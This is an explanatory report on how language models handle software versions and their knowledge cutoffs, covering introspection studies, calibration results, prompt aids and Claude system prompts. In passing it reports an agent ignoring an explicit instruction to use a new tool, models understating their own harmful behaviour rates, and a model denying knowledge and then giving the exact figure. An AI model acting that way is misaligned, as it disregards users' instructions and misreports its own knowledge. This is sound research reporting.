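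Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates signals for known entities, which suppress that default. The model declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers turned on the "known answer" signals for Batkin, the model consistently replied that he played chess.

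According to Anthropic, the same thing can happen without any intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Recognising the name switches off the default response, and the model makes something up.

### Could a familiar library name cause a confident wrong answer?

These results suggest a hypothesis about versions that nobody appears to have tested. Suppose a user asks when Ruby 2.7.9 came out. That version was never released, so the model has no date for it, but the familiar name "Ruby" could suppress the "can't answer" response. The model would then give a plausible date near those of the other 2.7 releases.

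Some of Ferrando and colleagues' examples count against the simplest form of this idea. The unknown-name signal was active on "20 Angry Men", although *12 Angry Men* is a famous film, and on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song. A familiar band or most of a familiar title was not enough to make the whole name look known. A wrong version number might also activate the signal, but 2.7.9 looks much more natural after 2.7.8 than "20" does before "Angry Men", so the signal could easily stay inactive.

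Researchers could test this by asking a model for the release dates of invented versions of famous and obscure libraries. If the hypothesis is right, the model should make up dates more often for the famous libraries. Researchers could then weaken the known-name signal in a model with downloadable weights. This should make the model invent fewer dates, but it should still date most well-known real releases correctly. Without this step, a difference between the two groups could have another cause. For example, the training data may contain more text about famous libraries' release schedules, which would make guessing easier.

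### Self-reports compared with outside observation

A model's report about itself is only useful if it contains something an outsider couldn't work out just as well. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without watching their own behaviour.

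*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied this standard to temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature had been high or low, and other models judged the same sentence. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, self-reflection gave no advantage in accuracy. A model asked to write something factual also tended to report a low temperature, so it was basing its answer on the request rather than the setting.

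Other experiments suggest that models have some access to their own internal states. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude models while they were running, and the models could sometimes detect the change. According to the same paper, however, a model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design of language models) without inspecting itself, only because its developer trained it to.

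Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such detections may show only that a model can detect something unusual. They added a condition in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone tampering with its activations. Four models with downloadable weights often reported tampering in this condition too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. They couldn't repeat the test on the original Claude model, so their result weakens the claim about Claude but doesn't refute it.

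In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) give the broadest evidence against relying on self-reports. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected. Then they asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

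| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, same questions | 0.35 |

The models' predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about AI in general. When a high rate of a behaviour was harmful, they predicted lower rates for themselves than for a generic agent. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were among the models, so the problem isn't limited to small or old ones. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

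These predictions were about behavior, and a model may judge its knowledge of a release date better than its response to an objection. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison would also work for software versions. A model would predict which libraries' newest releases it could name, and other models would make the same predictions about it. If their predictions were just as accurate, the model's confidence would mostly reflect how well known each library is, which download counts could show just as well.

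### Confidence in an answer and knowledge of a cutoff

A model can estimate fairly well which of its answers are reliable even if it cannot report when its training data end. The estimate draws on signals of familiarity and uncertainty that arise while the model works on a particular question, and no single question reveals the cutoff.

In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated US facts, such as inflation in June 2023 or a company's share price at the end of a month. In one version of each question, the model chose among three or four values. In the other, each value was listed twice, so the model also had to choose between claiming to know the answer and calling it a guess.

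The study reports that GPT-5 gave correct answers for 76% of facts but claimed to know only 38%. The two percentages cover different sets of facts, because only the 38% includes facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. On the 1,340 facts behind the 76%, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%, according to a calculation from the study's other results.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know (calculated) | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it didn't |
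|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

Guessing would give about 27%. All four models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know. This held within each period too, so the difference wasn't just due to their claiming to know older facts. GPT-5's 61% accuracy on facts it said it didn't know isn't necessarily a sign of poor self-knowledge, since "I don't know" is a reasonable reply at 61% confidence. The result is a serious problem for Qian and colleagues, who want to find questions about the past that a model can't already answer, but less of a problem for a user deciding which answers to trust.

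GPT-5 was especially cautious about exact numbers. It got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5%. In Sonatype's study, it also seldom gave upgrade advice with high confidence.

The study also estimated when each model's knowledge ended and when it stopped claiming to know answers. For GPT-5, both happened in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its declared cutoff. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after the middle of 2021, but it kept claiming to know answers until early 2023, seven quarters longer. The exact gap depends on the researchers' thresholds, though Llama's stayed at six or seven quarters under a looser setting. Llama 3.3 had given its declared cutoff correctly in the earlier news tests, so a model can state the right date and still be overconfident about facts from well before it.

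By contrast, Grok 4 gave a cutoff a year too early in the news tests but began refusing to answer at about the right point.

A date in the prompt can change whether a model claims to know something, with little effect on its accuracy. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When told that it was the end of December 2020, the model denied knowing Intel's share price for the following month, then gave the exact figure, 55.51, as a prediction.

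What a model needs to know about itself depends on the software question. It needs to judge its confidence in a single answer to give a release date for Ruby 2.7.7 or decline to give one for Ruby 2.7.9. It also needs to know its cutoff before it can warn a user that the version it calls newest may be out of date.

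## Trials of giving the model current information

If a model didn't learn about a library's newest release in training, the prompt can include that information. Researchers and companies have tried instructions, lists of versions, documentation files and web search. Supplying the missing fact usually helped a lot, but telling the model to be careful did not.

### An instruction, a list, and a list with documentation

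Wang and colleagues repeated their PinTrace tasks with three kinds of help, each time asking for a version in a comment beside every import:

1. *Instruction.* They told the model to avoid versions with known flaws, but named none.
2. *List.* They gave the model one version for each of the task's libraries. A program picked the newest release with no known flaw or, failing that, the release with the fewest. It found a flaw-free release for 91% of the libraries.
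3. *List and documentation.* They added descriptions of 20 functions from those exact versions, which a keyword search had matched to the wording of the task.

The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one flawed version.

| Model | No help | Instruction | List | List and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
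| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7 | 51.9 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4 | 49.4 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.7 | 50.8 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7 | 36.8 | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 19.1 | 17.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7 | 49.9 | 27.6 | 26.6 |

The instruction made almost no difference for nine of the models. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't match a version number to that version's known flaws while it writes, even if the flaws were public before the model's cutoff.

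For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of flawed tasks rose by four percentage points, and the share of library uses with a flawed version rose from 39% to 47%. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this rise, but their method may have contributed to it. If the instruction made the model leave out more version numbers, their program would have filled the gaps with the newest releases, some of which, such as Django 6.0.1, have known flaws. They don't report how many versions the models wrote under the instruction, so the cause is unclear.

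The list cut the share of flawed tasks by 14 to 36 percentage points, and the share of flawed library uses by 11 to 31. The paper's discussion gives 20 to 36, which doesn't match its table. The researchers used the same database of flaws to build the list and to score the answers, so the trial mainly measured whether models copy a version they are given, which they mostly did.

Some flawed versions remained because about 9% of the libraries had no flaw-free release. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models also added libraries that weren't on the list, because more than 9% of every model's library uses involved a flawed version. But GPT-5.4's share was 10%, and a few popular libraries without a safe release could account for the difference.

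The list also made the code more likely to install. The researchers tested this on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks that come with tests. These are the results for five of the ten models:

| Model | Installed and passed the code check, no help | With the list | Passed the tests, no help | With the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 91% | 49% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 92% | 18% | 52% |
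| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 90% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23% | 79% | 8% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 90% | 7% | 46% |

Compatibility rose for all ten models, and nine of them passed far more tests. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose pass rate fell by two points. It had little to gain because most of its failures had nothing to do with installation. Without help, only 21 of its 724 programs stopped before the tests could start, compared with 611 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two-point drop means little, because the two pass rates seem to cover different tasks. The percentages with the list are only possible if they are shares of 630 tasks, not 724.

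The added documentation helped little. Compared with the list alone, it raised the test pass rate for four models and lowered it for six, with the largest fall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 46% to 42%). This may be because the keyword search used the wording of the task, which describes a goal rather than the functions the code will need.

Wang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't solve the problem. But their list was also text in a prompt, so the narrower conclusion is that an instruction without data doesn't work. They reported their findings to the models' developers, and OpenAI's support channel replied that "there's no built-in CVE check when suggesting versions". (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.)

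### Google's documentation file

Google had the same problem with its own product. In 2025 it replaced the library that programmers use to call Gemini models. Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a record of a June 2026 talk by Google DeepMind's Mark McDonald, describes a user asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for code to connect to Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code for the old library and chose a model that Google had already shut down, so the code would have failed the first time anyone ran it.

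Schmid and McDonald responded with a "skill", a file of instructions that a coding agent opens when they are relevant to its task. Their skill lists the current models and libraries, shows short code samples and links to the documentation. They tested it on 117 requests for Python or TypeScript code and counted a request as a failure if the model used an old library.

| Model | Without the file | With the file |
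|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 17.1% |

Google tested its own models on its own product and wrote both the requests and the rule for passing, so an outside check would be useful. The rule was lenient, because code could pass by using the new library even if it didn't work. McDonald called the method "scrappy". Models given the file also received the standard instructions from Google's command-line agent and a tool for downloading documentation, so the file wasn't the only difference between the two columns. Still, a rise from 28% to 97% is far too large to be chance, and it makes sense that a model uses a new library more often once it has the library's name and a working example.

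Two models did better with a shorter file. The first version pointed agents to two technical specifications of more than 80,000 tokens each. When the team removed those links, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 54% to 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 97% to 99%. Gemini 3 Flash got two fewer of the 117 requests right, which McDonald attributed to the missing information. But Google's two published results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the original file also differ by two requests, so that drop could be noise.

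The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 70.9% of the requests without the file and 93.2% with it. McDonald attributed the higher score without the file to a later knowledge cutoff and to post-training on examples that use the new library. The post-training probably mattered more, because the model's listed cutoff of January 2025 is the same as Gemini 3 Pro's and falls a month before the new library came out. If that date is right, pretraining can't have taught the model much about the library. McDonald pointed out that this kind of post-training doesn't help other library makers, because they don't train Gemini.

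Before writing the skill, the team tried an instruction file that programmers paste into their projects. It worked well, but it added almost 6,000 tokens to every request, and hardly anyone knew about it. The skill uses about 100 tokens until the agent opens it. However, Schmid and McDonald cite work by the web company Vercel suggesting that instructions the agent always sees can be more effective than skills.

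Skills also go out of date. Users have to update them by hand and get no warning when a file is a year old. An agent with an old skill would follow outdated instructions presented as current, which could be worse than having no file.

### When the documentation contradicts the model's memory

A model may keep using old code even when the prompt includes the new documentation. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), an early study by Chong Wang and colleagues (a different team from PinTrace's), measured outdated usage without documentation in the prompt. Across eight Python libraries, models used deprecated functions, which maintainers have marked for removal, in 25% to 38% of cases.

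Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested how models perform when the prompt does describe the change. They collected 270 changes from the release notes of Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy, all published after December 2023, by which time the tested models' training data had ended. The maintainers had deprecated or removed a function in 45 cases, altered one in 128, and added one in 97. The researchers asked 11 models to write an example that used each change correctly.

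They measured whether the code used the change at all, as judged by GPT-5 mini, which agreed with human markers 91% of the time. They also measured whether the code ran in the exact library version that introduced the change.

| What the prompt contained | Used the change | Ran, among those that used it | Used it and ran, among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the change | 75% | 43% | 34% |
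| Description and documentation | 93% | 66% | 58% |
| The same, and a request to reason first | 94% | 68% | 60% |
| The same, and a request to check the answer | 95% | 74% | 67% |

The first two columns are averages that give each kind of change equal weight. The last column comes from adding up the study's counts for all 2,970 attempts.

Giving the model documentation helped most. Asking it to reason before writing code added little, but asking it to check its finished code against the documentation added more. The 11.33% combined gain that Ashik and colleagues report for these two requests is relative; the share of code that ran rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from 66% to 74%.

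Altered functions were harder than new ones. With documentation, only 58% of the examples for altered functions ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes conflict most with what the model learned in training, because the function keeps its name while its parameters change. New functions led to errors when they resembled old ones. GPT-4o mini received the documentation for NumPy's new function `unique_values` but called the older function `unique`.

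Memory doesn't explain all the failures. Even with every kind of help, 781 examples used the change but didn't run, and 48% of those failed for unrelated reasons such as syntax errors. The study didn't test unchanged functions for comparison, so it can't show how much of the remaining failure is ordinary bad coding. The models it tested are old, and most are small. The best, GPT-4o mini, produced working examples for 80% of the changes with every kind of help (calculated from the study's counts).

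Newer agents can still override an instruction. In Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026), a team asked an agent to set up a project for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing platform. The agent used an old generator. When the team told it to use the new tool, "the SPFx CLI", it treated the name as imprecise wording and used the old generator again. Microsoft thinks the new name was part of the problem because it sounds like a description of the old tool. It recommends naming both the command to avoid and its replacement. This advice is useful and based on observed failures, but Microsoft gives no failure rates and doesn't name the model.

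PinTrace's list worked better than that instruction, perhaps because a version number needs less interpretation. A model can copy "2.32.4" without changing the rest of its code, but to use a new tool or parameter, it has to write code it has rarely seen.

### Search results that disagree

Web search should help most with questions about the newest version, but the answer depends on which page the assistant finds. In early 2026, users of a forum for the programming language Fortran asked several assistants for the latest version of LFortran, a Fortran compiler. They posted the answers in *Unhelpful AI when asked for lfortran latest version*:

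| Assistant | Version given | Release date given |
|---|---|---|
| Duck.ai | 0.19.0 | 31 January 2026 |
| Qwant | 0.36.1 | None quoted |
| g.ai | 0.45.0 | 24 December 2024 |
| ChatGPT | 0.49.0 | 15 March 2025 |
| Claude | 0.59.0 | 14 January 2025 |
| Grok | 0.59.0 | 14 January 2026 |
| Le Chat | 0.59.0 | 14 January 2026 |

The thread supports the last two answers. According to the user who started it, version 0.59.0 came out on 14 January 2026, and the project's GitHub page dates 0.19.0 to 29 April 2023. Duck.ai had therefore given a release almost three years old a date from that week.

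One reader blamed outdated sources such as Wikipedia, writing that every model had searched the web. This explanation is convincing for ChatGPT, because its answer cited Wikipedia and another user confirmed that the article still listed 0.49.0 with the same date. But it doesn't explain the three older versions, and nothing in the thread shows that Duck.ai or Qwant had searched. They may have answered from memory.

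Claude did search, and reported the right version from GitHub with the wrong year. Comparing the answers exposes the mistake, because 0.59.0 can't have come out in January 2025 if 0.49.0 came out that March. Le Chat got both the version and the year right, but its source was the forum thread itself, where users had just posted the answer. For another project, gtk-fortran, it relied on another thread on the same forum and gave 4.4.0. After the user logged in and asked again, it cited GitHub and gave the correct version, 4.9.0.

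The assistants needed the project's own release page. A reliable check would go like this:

1. Open the list of releases that the maintainers publish. For LFortran this is on GitHub, while for a Python library it is PyPI.
2. Leave out previews and withdrawn releases, unless the user wants them.
3. Take the highest version number, staying within the series the user needs if the project maintains several.
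4. Copy the release date from the same entry as the version.
5. Give the version, its date and the day of the check.

In early February, the answer for LFortran would have been "0.59.0, released on 14 January 2026, according to the project's release page on 3 February 2026". A reader who finds that sentence a year later can see that it needs checking again. The fourth step would have caught Claude's wrong year and Duck.ai's invented date.

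Search can still fail if the assistant relies on a summary of the release page or on an outdated copy. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek used an old index of Java libraries. A program that reads the registry's data directly avoids both problems.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about dates

Developers can also give a model information about itself. Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its Claude apps, so readers can see how the prompts have changed. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2026) includes a prompt from July 2024, and its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes one from September 2026.

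| | Claude Opus 3, July 2024 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | "Claude", with no version | Claude Fable 5.1, plus the names of other current models |
| Today's date | Included | Included |
| Cutoff | Knowledge "last updated" in August 2023 | "Reliable knowledge cutoff" at the end of June 2026 |
| Later events | Answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would | The same for June 2026, but also admit that the answer may be outdated, suggest a web search, and neither confirm nor deny claims it can't check |
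| Doubtful details | Warn about possible hallucination on very obscure subjects | Say when it can't verify a figure or name, and say it doesn't know if it has no real basis for one |

The early prompt called for a warning when an answer contained details "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". This resembles Kalai and colleagues' idea of facts that appear only once in the training text. The release date of a minor library would often fit that description, but a stale version number wouldn't, because it appears on thousands of pages. The newer instruction to mention when knowledge could be out of date covers stale versions much better.

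Anthropic can change the system prompt without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows that the prompt listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the company's most recent models on 30 October, and Fable 5.2 by 9 November. Opus 4.7 could then name a model released nine months after its January 2026 cutoff.

Anthropic also adds individual facts to its prompts. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, described events of June 2026 and stated that the model knew about them "only from this notice". The autumn 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, preserved in Anthropic's *System prompts*, included the winner of the 2024 US presidential election. This can weaken the election test described earlier for telling models apart, because in an app that uses such a prompt, even an older model could copy the winner's name from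 it. Asking for the electoral vote would be better, since the prompts didn't include it.

### Which cutoff the prompt gives

Anthropic publishes two cutoffs, the reliable one and the end of the training data, and the system prompts use the reliable one. Anthropic doesn't always make clear on its pages which date it means. The first two columns below come from Anthropic's *Models overview* as it stood in April 2026, and the last comes from its help page on training data.

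| Model | Reliable cutoff | Training data cutoff | "Trained on data up until" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 |

The help page used the same phrase for two kinds of date. For Haiku 4.5 it gave the end of the training data, but for Sonnet 4.6 it gave the reliable cutoff, five months before its training data ended. A reader checking the page to see whether Sonnet 4.6 could have learned about an October 2025 release would wrongly conclude that it couldn't. By October 2026 the models overview gave a single date for each model and referred readers to another page for the distinction.

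Giving the model the earlier date is cautious, but it can stop the model from confirming things it learned in training. The prompt for Haiku 4.5 set the cutoff at the end of January 2025 and told the model neither to agree with nor to deny claims about anything later. NumPy 2.2.5 came out in April 2025, and Haiku 4.5's training data ran until July. If a user asked whether the release existed, a model that followed the prompt would decline to confirm it, even if it had learned about the release in training.

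### What a system prompt can and can't fix

A system prompt can supply the few facts that a model can't reliably get from training, such as today's date, its own name and its cutoff. It can also get the model to state how outdated its answer may be, though this doesn't add to the information the model has.

A prompt can't list the newest release of every library. PyPI alone has more than 600,000 packages, and any list would soon be out of date. Adding the current date doesn't guarantee that the model uses it throughout its answer. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, a year in the prompt changed the year a model stated far more readily than the year its verb tenses implied. An instruction to flag uncertain answers only works if the model can identify which of its version numbers are doubtful, which is hard when the outdated number is also the most familiar one.

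Many programmers never benefit from this text. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to the prompts don't apply to the API, through which other companies' products send requests to Claude. The makers of those products have to supply the date, the model's name and the cutoff themselves. A bare API request contains none of these, which fits the forum reports of Claude models giving an older version's name when users queried them directly.

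Programmers can copy the published prompt into their own requests, but they won't reproduce the app exactly. Anthropic publishes only one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on.

No published trial appears to measure how these prompts affect answers about software versions. Because Anthropic's prompt is public, researchers could run such a trial through the API, asking the same questions with no system prompt, with only the date and cutoff, with Anthropic's full prompt, and with a tool that looks up the registry. The first three conditions should differ mainly in how often answers include a warning that they may be out of date.
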